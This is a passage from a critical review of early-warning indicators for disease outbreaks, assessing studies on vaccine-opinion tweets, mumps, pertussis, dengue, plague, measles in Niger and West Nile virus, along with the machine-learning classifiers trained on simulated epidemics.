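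Autocorrelation, the most direct measure of slow recovery, gave the weakest support. In weekly counts of pro-vaccine tweets, it showed no trend or tended to fall before the outbreak. In an earlier thesis, Pananos (2016) reported a significant rise in the autocorrelation of anti-vaccine tweets, but the published study found such a rise in only one of three data sets, the one with GPS coordinates, which contains about one anti-vaccine tweet a day.

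Pananos and colleagues suggested that online memory may be too short for weekly counts to capture, because a typical news item on social media lasts less than a day. This explanation fits poorly with their own model. With the values they chose for κ and δ, a disturbance in opinion takes 1.4 years to halve when people see no risk in the vaccine, and 6.9 years when the perceived risk is 80% of the way to the tipping point. Slowing on that scale should be as visible in weekly counts as in daily ones. The persistence of tweets from one day to the next probably came from something faster, such as the news cycle.

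The variance could also have a simpler explanation, because it tends to rise with the number of tweets, even after detrending. Pananos and colleagues argued that growth in Twitter's user base could not account for the fall after the outbreak. But public interest in measles could have grown and then faded without any change in how firmly people held their views. The coefficient of variation corrects for the number of tweets, so its rise in California's pro-vaccine tweets is the best evidence against this explanation.

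California and the United States are also poor controls for each other, because California is part of the United States and people in both followed the same news. A country with stable vaccination rates and no outbreak would have been a better comparison. Pananos and colleagues had only a simulated control, in which the indicators stayed flat on average around outbreaks far from the tipping point. Even in simulations that approached the tipping point and retreated, only 63% to 67% of runs had the predicted rise and fall in any given indicator. If an indicator were equally likely to rise or fall in each half of the record, 25% of runs would have this pattern by chance.

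Support for vaccination never collapsed. Coverage in California began to recover after the outbreak, before the state's ban on non-medical exemptions took effect, and Pananos and colleagues concluded that the population had approached the tipping point and then retreated. That may be right, but an alarm based on the same indicators would count as false under the usual scoring, since no transition followed. They acknowledged that slowing down cannot be used to predict whether a population will cross the tipping point or retreat. They also named vaccine scares in which coverage did fall steeply, such as the whooping cough scare in England and Wales in the 1970s, when it dropped to 30%. Those scares would be harder tests, but they happened before Twitter existed, so there are no tweets to analyze.

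Even a genuine signal in opinion would give little information about R. In the model, a person with measles infects 16 others if nobody is immune, so R passes 1 when more than one person in 16 is susceptible. Newborns replace about 2% of the population each year. If everyone were immune at the start, R would take about three years to reach 1 if all parents then stopped vaccinating, and almost 19 years if 80% continued. Online opinion might therefore give a very early warning, but case counts would still be needed to show whether measles could spread.

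Statewide averages also hide local outbreak risk. Vaccination at school entry had fallen to between 70% and 90% in many places and lower in some Los Angeles schools. By the model's figures, R among pupils at an isolated school with 80% vaccinated and no other immunity would be 3.2, however well protected the rest of California was. Pananos and colleagues noted as a limitation that the model does not include such clusters of low vaccination.

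### What one history can establish

Even if Kericho counts as a clear success for variance as an indicator, one success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true sensitivity anywhere from 5% to 100%. It would take 14 successes in 14 outbreaks to raise the lower limit to 80%. The false alarm rate is unknown because neither study applied its indicators to a real record without an outbreak.

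The Kericho data could have supplied a comparison period. The hospital's series starts in January 1965, almost 17 years before chloroquine began to fail, and those years cover a longer span than Harris and colleagues analysed. Applying the same ten indicators to them would give a first idea of how often the indicators rise at the same hospital, with the same seasons, when no outbreak follows.

A single history is better suited to checking the theory's assumptions. At Kericho, researchers can trace the drug's failure, the weather, the workers' travel and the size of the population to check whether R rose slowly and whether the hospital kept detecting the same share of infections. If the variance and autocorrelation had stayed flat for 11 years while a well-documented cause pushed malaria towards its threshold, researchers would have little reason to expect these indicators to work in messier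 records.

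## A trained classifier tried on mumps, pertussis, dengue and plague

Records from many places make it possible to compare places that had outbreaks with places that did not, which one hospital's records do not allow. Brett and Rohani (2020), in *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence*, compared 157 local authorities (units of local government) in England for mumps, and 48 US states and Washington, DC, for pertussis. They trained a classifier on simulated epidemics to combine several indicators into one score, rather than using the usual trend in a single indicator. They then applied the classifier to the real records, including those for dengue and plague, without refitting it.

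### Training on simulated epidemics

Brett and Rohani simulated 10,000 ten-year series of case reports, each starting with R below 1. In half of them, R rose irregularly and reached exactly 1 at the end, while in the rest it fluctuated with no overall trend. Population size, the rate of imported cases and the reporting probability varied between series so that the classifier would not depend on one set of conditions. The latent and infectious periods were those of mumps. The simulations did not include seasonality, although all four diseases are seasonal.

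From each series they calculated eight indicators: the mean, the standard deviation, the coefficient of variation, the variance divided by the mean, skewness, kurtosis, and the autocorrelation at lags of one and two reports. Each report covered four weeks. They weighted the reports with a half-life of 156 weeks instead of using a rolling window, so a report from three years ago counts half as much as the latest one. The calculation uses only past reports, so a health agency could run it as new reports arrive.

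The classifier then turns the eight indicators, x₁ to x₈, into a risk score D between 0 and 1:

D = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₈x₈

Logistic regression finds the weights w that best separate the series approaching the threshold from the others. Brett and Rohani added a penalty on large weights, which makes the classifier less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. The alarm sounds when D exceeds a fixed level. They chose the level that minimized the sum of the missed-transition and false-alarm rates, which treats the two errors as equally serious.

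The classifier had an average AUC of 0.68 on simulated series held back from the fitting. This is modest, given that the same model produced the training data. The score was not higher partly because every report counted equally, including those from the early years, when R could still be far below 1.

The classifier gave the most weight to skewness, kurtosis and the coefficient of variation, and these three alone did almost as well as all eight indicators. This is surprising because kurtosis and the coefficient of variation were the two worst indicators on their own, and in the import model the coefficient of variation does not change with R.

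The import model may also explain why the combination works. In that model, skewness equals (1 + R) times the coefficient of variation. With one import per infectious period, the coefficient of variation is 1, and skewness rises from 1.5 at R = 0.5 to 1.9 at R = 0.9. If imports drop to a quarter of that rate, the coefficient of variation doubles to 2 and skewness at R = 0.5 doubles to 3, although the disease is no nearer its threshold. Skewness alone therefore can't distinguish rarer imports from a higher R. A classifier can use the coefficient of variation, which depends on how rare imports are, to subtract their effect, and Brett and Rohani's classifier did give the coefficient a negative weight.

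A correct alarm from this classifier is therefore not direct evidence that variance and autocorrelation rose. In the same theory, skewness grows near the threshold because chains of infection get longer, but skewness does not measure how slowly case counts return to normal.

The weights still worked well when Brett and Rohani changed how R rose. Waning immunity tends to raise R quickly at first and then more slowly, while pathogen evolution can raise it slowly at first and then more quickly. Classifiers trained on only one of these patterns did no better on it than the classifier trained on both. Performance fell when population size, reporting and imports also drifted during the simulations, and retraining on such data recovered little of the loss.

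### Mumps in England

England began vaccinating infants against mumps in 1988, and cases fell rapidly. Outbreaks followed across the country in 2004 and 2005, mainly among people of university age, most of whom were born shortly before the infant programme began. Brett and Rohani applied the classifier to laboratory-confirmed cases, first for England as a whole. The risk score passed the alarm level around 2000, about four years before the outbreaks. Reports from the previous six years, when mumps was rare, carried at least three quarters of the weight in that score.

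The four-year lead is long, but Brett and Rohani measured it to the visible outbreak, not to the date when R passed 1. Like the Kericho result, it is also a single success, in this case at the national level. The local results are more informative because they include places where little happened.

Before 2000, an average of 4.6 local authorities were in alarm each week. By the start of 2004, the number had risen to 23. Brett and Rohani divided the authorities by the size of their 2004–2005 outbreak, using a statistical cut-off of 92 cases, and found that alarms were much more common in those that went on to have large outbreaks. A simulated country with the same mix of large and small outbreaks gave a similar pattern, though with more authorities in alarm in 2000.

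At the start of 2004, about 85% of the 157 authorities were still not in alarm. The earlier average of 4.6 authorities in alarm amounts to about 240 authority-weeks of alarm a year, when the outbreak was still at least four years away. Brett and Rohani acknowledged that their alarm level produced a relatively large number of false positives before 2004, which could lead health officials to stop paying attention. Raising the level to 0.65 removed most of these false positives but shortened the warning.

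Population size may explain part of the difference between the two groups. The cut-off of 92 cases was not adjusted for population, so populous authorities were more likely to count as having a large outbreak. They also record more cases in quiet years, which provides more data for calculating the indicators. Brett and Rohani found that authorities with bigger outbreaks tended to go into alarm earlier, and suggested this explanation. Leaving out the 32 authorities that recorded no mumps between 1990 and 2004 made little difference, but population size could still have an effect among the rest.

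Brett and Rohani also tried each indicator separately on the mumps data, which gives more direct evidence about slowing down than the classifier's weights can. Combining the indicators through machine learning performed only slightly better than using autocorrelation at either lag or the variance divided by the mean alone. These are the indicators that the import model favours.

### Pertussis in the United States

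Reported pertussis in the United States fell through the 1950s and 1960s, reached its lowest point in the mid-1970s and then began to rise. The rise varied by state. In Massachusetts, for example, incidence increased through the 1980s and 1990s, but in Louisiana it stayed flat until the 2000s.

Brett and Rohani used monthly reports from 1980 to 2000. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each state's incidence over the whole period and labelled the state resurgent if the line sloped upwards significantly. Counting Washington, DC, as a state, 37 states were resurgent and 12 were not. They then ran the classifier forward from 1980 and checked how well its alarms matched the labels.

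From 1990 onwards, the classifier raised alarms for nearly all of the 37 resurgent states and for 30% to 50% of the 12 others, or about four to six states. It thus agreed with the labels for roughly 43 to 45 of the 49 states, compared with 37 if every state had been called resurgent. False alarms at this rate would matter far more for a disease with rarer outbreaks. The AUC passed 0.8 around 1992 and eventually levelled off near 0.9.

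Some of the false alarms have plausible explanations. Brett and Rohani attributed those in Delaware and Oklahoma to isolated outbreaks in under-vaccinated communities, and suggested that the one in Wyoming reflected a late resurgence that the straight line had missed. But they proposed these explanations after seeing the alarms, and they did not examine the correct alarms as closely.

A bigger problem is that the labels partly depend on the data used to predict them. A state is labelled resurgent based on the slope of its case counts over the 20 years to 2000, and 12 of those years had already passed by the time of an alarm in 1992. If pertussis had no real trend in any state and the monthly counts varied at random, the slope over the first 12 years would still have a correlation of about 0.46 with the slope over all 20, because they share data. Any method that detects rising cases would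 therefore seem to predict the labels to some extent.

Brett and Rohani made the comparison needed to judge this by fitting a straight line to the data available up to each date and using its significance as the score. This regression did about as well as the classifier until the mid-1990s. It then did better, which was inevitable because by 2000 it was the same calculation as the one used to assign the label.

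Mean incidence alone did clearly worse than the classifier, but it is a weak baseline because it measures how much pertussis a state reports, not whether the amount is growing. A state with thorough reporting and a flat trend can score higher than one where pertussis is resurging but most cases are missed. The straight line is a fairer comparison because it measures growth.

The pertussis test is therefore better evidence that the classifier can recognise a rise in cases than that it can forecast one. The data begin in 1980, after the national rise had started, and the labels do not depend on when R passed 1. Brett and Rohani could not measure lead times as they had for mumps, because the year of the first large outbreak varied widely between states. A classifier that recognises a rise early would still be useful to a health agency, but on this evidence a straight line drawn through a plot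 of the cases would have worked almost as well.

Brett and Rohani also refitted the classifier to the pertussis data, using the state labels as the target and only the three most important indicators, and then applied it to the other diseases. The plague alarm came on the same day as before, and the national alarms for mumps and dengue came within two months of the originals. Brett and Rohani took this as a sign that rising R leaves the same statistical traces in very different diseases. But the original classifier was trained on simulated approaches to R = 1, while the refitted one had learned to recognise states with rising case counts. Their similar alarms may also mean that both respond largely to growth in cases.

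### Dengue in Puerto Rico

Dengue virus has four serotypes, DENV-1 to DENV-4. Infection gives lifelong immunity to the same serotype but only brief protection against the others. Each serotype can therefore run short of susceptible people, then fade out or persist at a low level until enough of them accumulate for it to return. That slow build-up is the kind of change the theory requires. Brett and Rohani ran the classifier separately on weekly confirmed cases of each serotype in Puerto Rico.

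| Serotype | When the alarm sounded | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| DENV-1 | Around 1998 | A small rise in cases |
| DENV-1 | About a year before the 2009 outbreak | The outbreak |
| DENV-2 | 1998 | No large outbreak |
| DENV-2 | Start of 2004 | The 2006 outbreak, which took off 18 months after the alarm |
| DENV-3 | About 1999, lasting until about 2004 | A small outbreak in late 2001, with at most 22 confirmed cases a week |
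| DENV-3 | About six months before the 2008 outbreak | The outbreak |
| DENV-4 | About four months before the late-1998 outbreak | The outbreak |
| DENV-4 | 2007 | The serotype had just returned to the island |

Four of the eight alarms gave advance warning of a substantial outbreak. The longest alarm, for DENV-3, lasted about five years but coincided with only a small outbreak. An agency that acted on it would have spent those years preparing for an epidemic that did not arrive until four years after the alarm ended, and would then have had six months' notice of that epidemic.

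All four serotypes also triggered alarms around 1998 or 1999. This suggests a shared cause, such as weather, mosquito numbers or more testing, and makes it harder to treat the eight alarms as separate trials. The shorter lead times are also difficult to interpret because dengue is seasonal and the classifier had not been trained on a seasonal disease, so a warning four to six months ahead could partly reflect the ordinary yearly rise.

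The classifier missed the return of DENV-1 in 2007. The serotype had been absent for years, so its case counts were zero and had no fluctuations to measure. Brett and Rohani said that no method based on trends in case reports could anticipate such a reintroduction, or the sudden arrival of a new virus from animals. Once DENV-1 was circulating again, the classifier gave warning of the larger outbreak in 2009.

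For the 2006 outbreak of DENV-2, Brett and Rohani again compared the classifier with a straight line fitted to the logarithm of past cases. This time the line did worse, even with a more lenient alarm level. This is the study's best evidence that the classifier adds something to a plain trend, but it comes from one outbreak, and a single line from 1995 onwards is poorly suited to a disease that repeatedly rises and falls.

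### Plague in Madagascar

Madagascar's 2017 plague outbreak developed over weeks, whereas mumps and pertussis had taken years. Using daily reports of bubonic plague, the classifier gave an alarm 27 days after the first case, about 30 days before the outbreak took off in late September. By then it had about four weeks of data, far too little to measure slower recovery reliably.

Bubonic plague also fits the theory less well than the other three diseases. People usually catch it from fleas that were infected by rodents. Human cases can therefore increase because the disease is spreading among rats, even though each human case causes almost no others. Pneumonic plague, which infects the lungs, can spread from person to person through droplets, but Brett and Rohani did not use the pneumonic cases.

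Later work cast doubt on the plague case counts. Ten Bosch, Andrianaivoarimanana and colleagues (2022), in *Analytical framework to evaluate and optimize the use of imperfect diagnostics*, reanalysed samples from 2,136 patients whom clinicians had reported as suspected plague cases. No single test was fully reliable, so they compared three kinds of test to estimate how often each was wrong and how many patients were infected. They estimated that 25% of the reported bubonic cases and 4% of the pneumonic ones were infected, if the samples were of good quality. If half of the samples from infected patients contained no detectable bacteria, the figures would rise to 45% and 9%.

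*Factors Influencing Atypical Clinical Presentations during the 2017 Madagascar Pneumonic Plague Outbreak* reports that few of the hospital patients studied had confirmed or probable plague, but 55% had antibiotics active against plague in their blood on admission. It concludes that clinicians had probably diagnosed plague too often, and that antibiotics might also have made some infected patients test negative.

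A change in the share of wrong diagnoses can create a false trend. The proportion of reported bubonic cases that were truly infected was about half as high during the main outbreak as in the weeks before it, which ten Bosch and colleagues linked to the attention the outbreak was receiving. The alarm came in late August, before reporting was least accurate, so the wrong diagnoses cast more doubt on the outbreak that the classifier was supposed to predict than on the alarm itself. Reported bubonic cases doubled every 13 days in the first six weeks, but estimated true infections doubled only every 24 days, so the real outbreak grew less abruptly than reported.

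The same estimate implies that infections were probably already growing when the alarm sounded, since day 27 falls within those six weeks. The 30 days may therefore be the time between an early stage of growth and a later one. In a review co-written by ten Bosch, Delecroix and colleagues said it was unclear how the faulty counts had affected Brett and Rohani's result. Running the classifier on the corrected counts would be a simple way to find out.

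### Later classifiers

Brett and Rohani's method is simple by current standards. Since 2024, researchers have trained neural networks and other classifiers on larger sets of simulated epidemics. These classifiers often score nearly perfectly on further simulations, but their scores on real records are much less consistent. *Koopman Representations for Early Outbreak Warning and Minimal Counterfactual Intervention* (2026), for example, reports an accuracy above 0.99 in telling large simulated outbreaks from contained ones using five days of data. That classifier relies heavily on early growth in cases and on the falling number of susceptible people, so it identifies outbreaks that have already begun.

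Chakraborty, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *An early warning indicator trained on stochastic disease-spreading models with different noises*, trained a neural network on 100,000 simulated epidemics. They varied the type of randomness because it affects how variance and autocorrelation behave. The randomness was constant in size in some simulations, grew with the number of people infected in others, and came from individual infections, recoveries and deaths in the rest. R rose in every simulation but reached 1 in only some, so the network had to learn more than whether R was rising. One version used the last 500 points of a series and another the last 100. On new simulations, the 500-point version had an AUC close to 1.

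Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the classifier on daily COVID-19 cases in Edmonton, Canada, from March 2020 to July 2023. They estimated R from the case reports and extracted seven stretches of at least eight weeks in which R stayed below 1 until the end, when it reached 1. The 100-point version of the classifier had an AUC of 0.71. The 500-point version, the variance and the autocorrelation all scored below 0.5, worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues attributed the 500-point version's failure to the shortness of the real series.

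The comparison series in this test were the same seven stretches with the last four weeks removed. They were treated as having no transition because R had not yet reached 1, although it did so four weeks later. An alarm in one of them therefore counted as false, even though it would have been a correct warning a month ahead. The 100-point version detected every transition but also gave an alarm in about half of the shortened series. Those alarms lowered its score, although an agency might have found them useful. The test therefore measures whether a method can tell an imminent crossing from one a month away. It cannot show how often the method would give an alarm where no wave was coming.

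To make the training more varied, Miry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for Disease Outbreak Prediction*, combined the simulated epidemics with simulations of randomly generated systems that have a similar threshold but need not resemble a disease. An earlier network by Bury and colleagues had learned from such systems alone. The new network was right in about 99% of simulated epidemics, even when the researchers hid parts of the series. On influenza data from the United Kingdom, it had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for Chakraborty and colleagues' network. On the Edmonton data, the new network did worse than Chakraborty and colleagues' network, with an AUC of 0.43 against 0.59. Bury and colleagues' network scored 0.11, meaning it nearly always rated the wrong series as closer to a transition.

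In *Early detection of disease outbreaks and non-outbreaks using incidence data*, Gao, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) returned to a design closer to Brett and Rohani's, reducing each series to a few statistics and giving those to a standard classifier. They produced 32 candidates, one for each combination of four sets of simulations, two sets of statistics and four types of classifier. All 32 had an AUC above 0.99 on new simulations.

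The study tested all 32 candidates on four real data sets: 19 stretches of COVID-19 data from Singapore, 194 from 18 countries, the Edmonton series, and SARS in Hong Kong in 2003. Only 16 reached 90% accuracy in Singapore, and only nine exceeded 90% in the 18 countries. Most of the candidates that recognised the COVID-19 outbreaks also gave alarms for SARS, which was dying out. Two candidates did well on all four data sets and had a perfect AUC in Edmonton. Both applied logistic regression to five early-warning indicators, the simplest kind of design in the study.

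The table sets the scores on the Edmonton record side by side.

| Method | AUC | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Variance and lag-1 autocorrelation | Below 0.5 | Chakraborty and colleagues |
| Bury and colleagues' network | Below 0.5 | Chakraborty and colleagues |
| Bury and colleagues' network | 0.11 | Miry and colleagues |
| Chakraborty and colleagues' network, 100-point version | 0.71 | Chakraborty and colleagues |
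| Chakraborty and colleagues' network | 0.59 | Miry and colleagues |
| Miry and colleagues' network | 0.43 | Miry and colleagues |
| Best two of 32 simple classifiers | 1.00 | Gao and colleagues |

With seven series of each kind, the AUC of a method that guesses would have a standard error of 0.16 if the series were independent, so a score between about 0.2 and 0.8 is hard to distinguish from guessing. Every network's reported score except the 0.11 falls in that range, so the ranking is weak evidence that one network is better than another.

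Selection partly explains the two perfect scores. Gao and colleagues chose the best of the 32 candidates by their performance on the real data, so these scores don't measure how well the winners would do elsewhere. Choosing the candidates on three data sets and testing them on the fourth would have been more convincing.

The non-outbreak data also differed from the outbreak data in ways unrelated to a threshold. All 1,200 SARS series came from the same 58 days of a single decline in Hong Kong, so they amount to little more than one example. They also recorded how many people were currently ill, whereas the COVID-19 series recorded new cases. A classifier could separate the two groups because the SARS series were smoother or because they were falling. The Singapore source data were weekly totals, which Gao and colleagues spread evenly over seven days. A two-week series, the shortest they allowed,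 could then contain as few as two different numbers, too few for any method to measure how fast a disturbance dies away.

More simulated data will not fix this if real epidemics differ from the simulations. *Learning from the past* (2024) makes that point about such classifiers in general and proposes training them instead on artificial variations of real transitions, which keep features of the original record that a simple model would miss. The approach could suit recurring diseases such as dengue, but it needs at least one well-recorded transition to copy, which a new disease does not have.

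## Tests on models fitted to outbreaks of measles and West Nile virus

Researchers can make simulated epidemics more realistic by first fitting the model to case records. They adjust its transmission rate, imports and reporting until it reproduces a real series, and then run it forward hundreds of times, whereas Kericho had only one outbreak. They know R at every moment of each run, so they can check whether an indicator changed as R approached 1. Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination*, chose this approach because an indicator can rise before a real outbreak for reasons unrelated to slowing down, and researchers can't detect this without knowing R.

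Standard transmission models slow down near R = 1 because of how they are built, so success in a test on a fitted model shows only that the indicators can detect the slowing through a realistic amount of noise, not that the real disease slowed down. Failure would be more informative, since an indicator that misses slowing down in a model where it certainly occurs is unlikely to detect it in clinic records.

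### Measles in four cities of Niger

Tredennick and colleagues used weekly measles reports from 1995 to 2005 in Agadez, Maradi, Niamey and Zinder. The cities' average populations ranged from about 150,000 to 750,000, and their outbreaks came two to five years apart. For each city, they estimated 14 quantities from the reports, including the seasonal pattern of transmission, the rate of imported cases and the share of cases reported. They fixed vaccination coverage at 70%.

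Across the four cities, the fitted models explained between 55% (Agadez) and 89% (Maradi) of the variation in the next week's count, and they fitted the data better than a standard seasonal forecasting model in every city. But these predictions restart each week from the latest reports. The tests of the indicators used model runs of 40 years or more without that correction, which are much harder to get right.

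To simulate re-emergence, Tredennick and colleagues started each run as if a large outbreak had just ended. They removed all infections and cut the number of susceptible people to one of six levels, ranging from almost zero to half of its fitted starting value. Births then rebuilt the susceptible group, and R rose. The researchers ran each level 500 times in each city. They took the period from the start of the run to the end of the year in which average R reached 1, and split it in half. They used the AUC to compare the second halves, near the threshold, with the first.

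To model elimination, the researchers raised vaccination coverage steadily from 70% towards 100%. They compared the period before coverage reached the level needed to stop transmission with an equally long period before the rise began.

| Indicator | Before re-emergence | Before elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Rose, strong signal | Fell, reliable |
| Variance | Rose, strong signal | Fell, reliable |
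| Autocovariance | Rose, strong signal | Fell, reliable |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Rose, strong signal | Unreliable |
| Variance divided by mean | Rose, strong signal | Unreliable |
| Coefficient of variation, skewness, kurtosis | Poor in all four cities | Unreliable |

The five strong indicators performed about equally well before re-emergence, with AUC values often near 1. Tredennick and colleagues argued that this was due to critical slowing down, because autocorrelation and variance rose together, which larger disturbances alone would not explain.

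That reasoning is sound, but the test has two weaknesses. According to their formulas, Tredennick and colleagues measured fluctuations around a single average for each half, without detrending, so a steady rise in cases could have raised both indicators. The second half also runs to the end of the year in which R reached 1, so it can include months of growth after that point. The plain mean did as well as the other four, as it had in the simulations of falling vaccine uptake.

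### When the susceptible group refills quickly

The indicators did worse when the simulated outbreak left more susceptible people behind, because R then returned to 1 sooner. As a rough estimate, suppose that R would be 15 if nobody were immune, that births and deaths each equal 5% of the population a year, and that 70% of newborns are vaccinated. The susceptible share would then take about five years to climb from zero to the level at which R equals 1, but only 2.7 years if it started halfway there. With the later start, each half of the period would contain about 70 weekly reports instead of about 130.

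At the mildest depletion tested, with half of the susceptible people left, AUC values were already low for most cities. Tredennick and colleagues found that all outbreaks in their fitted model for Niamey depleted the susceptible group further than that, compared with 26% in Zinder, 21% in Maradi and 0.9% in Agadez. The strongest results therefore apply to conditions that may be common in Niamey but are unusual in the other three cities. The time between outbreaks is even shorter when COVID-19 waves follow each other within months, a problem that Dablander and colleagues studied in simulations.

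Faster vaccination likewise made elimination harder to detect. Even at slower speeds, the indicators did worse before elimination than before re-emergence, the opposite of what O'Regan and Drake had found in simpler models. Tredennick and colleagues pointed out that measles in Niger does not fluctuate around a steady level before elimination. It is seasonal, causes irregular epidemics and sometimes disappears from a city, all of which obscure changes in autocorrelation. Results were worse in smaller cities, where chance has more influence. The test design may also explain part of the difference, since only the re-emergence test could include growth after the threshold.

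In the notes to the study's code (project-aero's *measles-ews*), Tredennick called the work a step towards an empirical test, "though with still a lot of help from the model". The team also let the transmission rate drift while fitting the model, and found no lasting trend in the rate. To test elimination, they added to the model a slow rise in vaccination that they had not observed in Niger.

### Reporting, behaviour and look-alike illnesses

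In the Niger model, each city reports a constant share of its cases. The model leaves out parents seeking vaccination when measles is in the news and clinics looking harder for cases during an outbreak. Either response could change the variance and autocorrelation of reported cases. Tredennick and colleagues also calculated the indicators from what they call expected cases, which seem to leave out the random reporting errors included in their fitted model.

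Another omission is misdiagnosis, which can happen because rubella and several other infections cause a similar fever and rash. In *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals*, Arnold and Ferrari simulated measles in a population of 500,000 with birth and death rates like Ghana's. They did not fit the model to an outbreak. In 100 runs, vaccination coverage of newborns fell to between 60% and 80%, and R rose to 1. In 100 matching runs, coverage stayed high. Each series ended when R reached 1 in the run with falling coverage.

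With a perfect diagnostic test, the AUC was 0.70 for variance and autocovariance, 0.68 for the mean and 0.62 for autocorrelation. These scores are far below the best ones from Niger, probably in part because no series continued past the threshold. Arnold and Ferrari also turned each indicator into an alarm that went off after several consecutive high readings. They measured accuracy as the average of the sensitivity and the share of stable runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%. The best alarms, based on the mean and the variance, had an accuracy of 72%. This is probably optimistic, because they chose the alarm settings that worked best on the same runs.

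Arnold and Ferrari then added look-alike illnesses and a test that correctly identifies 90% of measles cases and 90% of other illnesses. If look-alikes are seven times as common as measles, the test produces seven false positives for every nine true ones. These false positives only slightly reduced the indicators' performance when the look-alikes occurred at a steady rate. When the look-alikes came in epidemics, as rubella does, every indicator's AUC was within 0.05 of 0.5, the value expected from guessing. A rubella epidemic makes the recorded counts more variable and more persistent whether or not measles is approaching its threshold.

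The damage would therefore vary by country. Arnold and Ferrari cite estimates that rubella is about nine times as common as measles in Guinea-Bissau, while measles is 20 times as common as rubella in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An imperfect test might be good enough in the Democratic Republic of the Congo but not in Guinea-Bissau.

### West Nile virus in birds, mosquitoes, horses and people

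Agencies can monitor some diseases in several species at once, which might make up for sparse records. West Nile virus circulates between birds and mosquitoes. Mosquitoes also infect people and horses, which do not pass the virus on. Delecroix, ten Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate resilience indicators to anticipate vector-borne disease outbreaks*, tested whether combining data from these species gives a better warning. They simulated all of their case data, using a model with parameter values from earlier studies. They did not fit the model to an outbreak, so this test is further from real records than the one in Niger.

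They first confirmed that the model recovers more slowly as R approaches 1. For each value of R, they introduced five infected birds or mosquitoes into a virus-free population 1,000 times and timed how long the infections took to die out. They then simulated 100 series in which mosquitoes bit increasingly often, raising R from 0.7 to 1 over 428 weeks, and 100 in which R stayed at 0.8.

Delecroix and colleagues tried three combinations of data: human cases with horse data, mosquito data with data on a bird species that often dies of the virus, and mosquito data with data on a bird species that carries it without symptoms. Some of the combined indicators average the variance or autocorrelation of the separate series. Others first merge the series into one, for example by taking the weighted sum that varies most. The table gives the AUC values.

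| Indicators | One source | Several sources combined |
|---|---|---|
| All, average | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Based on variance, average | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Based on autocorrelation, average | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Best single result | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Worst single result | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On average, combining data sources helped little, and for variance it did not help at all, because the infections in all of these species come from the same chains of transmission. A chance cluster among the birds soon shows up in the mosquitoes too, so four series contain much less than four times the information in one. The best result, 0.94, came from averaging the variances of the mosquito data and the data on symptomless birds, compared with 0.88 for human cases alone.

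The benefit of combining was larger when data were poor. Delecroix and colleagues thinned the series, and separately reduced the chance of observing each infection to 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Every indicator lost accuracy, but the combined indicators based on variance lost less. The researchers did not identify a minimum amount of sampling. The combined indicators used up to four times as much data as the single ones, so the comparison does not show that an agency with a fixed budget should sample several species instead of sampling a single species more often.

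Autocorrelation did worse than variance because the series contained long stretches of zeros when R was low. These zeros made autocorrelation erratic and often high from the start, so it had little room to rise as R approached 1. The same problem applies to rare diseases in general.

Whether a species was central to transmission made no clear difference to how well the indicators worked. A health agency could therefore monitor whichever species is easiest, if enough of its infections are detected. The model assumed that the virus often spread to people and horses, but most real human infections cause no symptoms and go unrecorded. Delecroix and colleagues also left out seasonal changes, citing earlier work that found they had a limited effect. They suggested combining the indicators with temperature and rainfall, which other researchers already use to predict West Nile outbreaks. In their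 model, warming drove the biting rate up, so temperature readings might provide much of the warning.

### Measuring the first response instead of the recovery

Slow recovery is hard to observe if new disturbances keep arriving before the old ones have died away. In *Transient indicators of tipping points in infectious diseases* (2020), O'Regan, O'Dea and colleagues therefore studied what happens soon after a disturbance, using two measures. Reactivity is the fastest initial rate at which a small disturbance can grow, and maximum amplification is the largest size it can reach relative to its starting size.

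A disturbance can grow even below the threshold. Suppose one extra person is infected. The number of extra infected people shrinks on average, but each new infection removes someone from the susceptible group. If births are slow, the infections that follow leave that group nine people smaller at R = 0.9 but only one person smaller at R = 0.5. With the size of a disturbance defined as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the numbers of infected and susceptible people, reactivity rises from about 0.10 per infectious period at R = 0.5 to 0.40 at R = 0.9.

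O'Regan and colleagues simulated models set up to resemble measles and pertussis, and found that disturbances typically grew faster and larger as the threshold approached. Indicators designed to detect trends in the speed and size of this growth reliably sorted simulated case reports by level of vaccine uptake. This is useful evidence that short-term responses carry information about R, but sorting series by vaccine uptake is easier than raising an alarm on a specific date before an outbreak.

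These measures are more closely related to slowing down than they first appear. In the example, the nine missing susceptible people are the nine further infections in an average chain at R = 0.9, and longer chains also make recovery slower. Their practical advantage is that an agency might be able to measure the response from a shorter record.

Growth after a disturbance is not by itself a warning. Looker and colleagues found that in a standard model where R is below 1 even when nobody is immune, such growth is possible unless a large share of the population is infected. When the disease can spread, such growth is possible for most of an epidemic cycle but not right after the peak. An alarm would therefore have to depend on how strong the growth is and whether it is getting stronger. This requires clean measurements of both infected and susceptible people, but surveillance rarely counts the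 susceptible.

### Direct tests on measles case counts

In *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2015) tested a warning sign on two-weekly measles counts from 60 British cities between 1944 and 1966. They studied populations that are already vulnerable, where measles stays rare until a particular chain of infection takes hold. Their indicator is the rate of exponential growth over a short run of reports, rather than a measure of slowing down, so it detects the start of an outbreak after R has passed 1.

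An alarm counted as correct if infections exceeded 10% of the city's largest outbreak within the next five reports, or about two and a half months. The method did better than chance, but Kuehn and colleagues called the situation "far from ideal". Very short runs of reports gave false alarms because the growth rate was too uncertain, while long runs caught few outbreaks. As described, their scoring rule does not exclude alarms raised when infections were already above the 10% level. It also uses the largest outbreak in the whole record, which nobody could have known in advance. Many large British cities had measles epidemics about every two years in this period, so a forecast based only on the date would have been a useful comparison.

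There is even less direct evidence on critical slowing down itself. In 2020, Harris and colleagues described their malaria study as the first empirical test of slowing down in a disease returning to sustained transmission. For measles, the closest thing to a field test of variance and autocorrelation is a study by Pananos and colleagues, which used tweets and online searches rather than case counts. Measles is among the diseases simulated most often in research on slowing down, but there seems to be no published test of whether variance and autocorrelation rose in measles case counts before a known crossing of R = 1.

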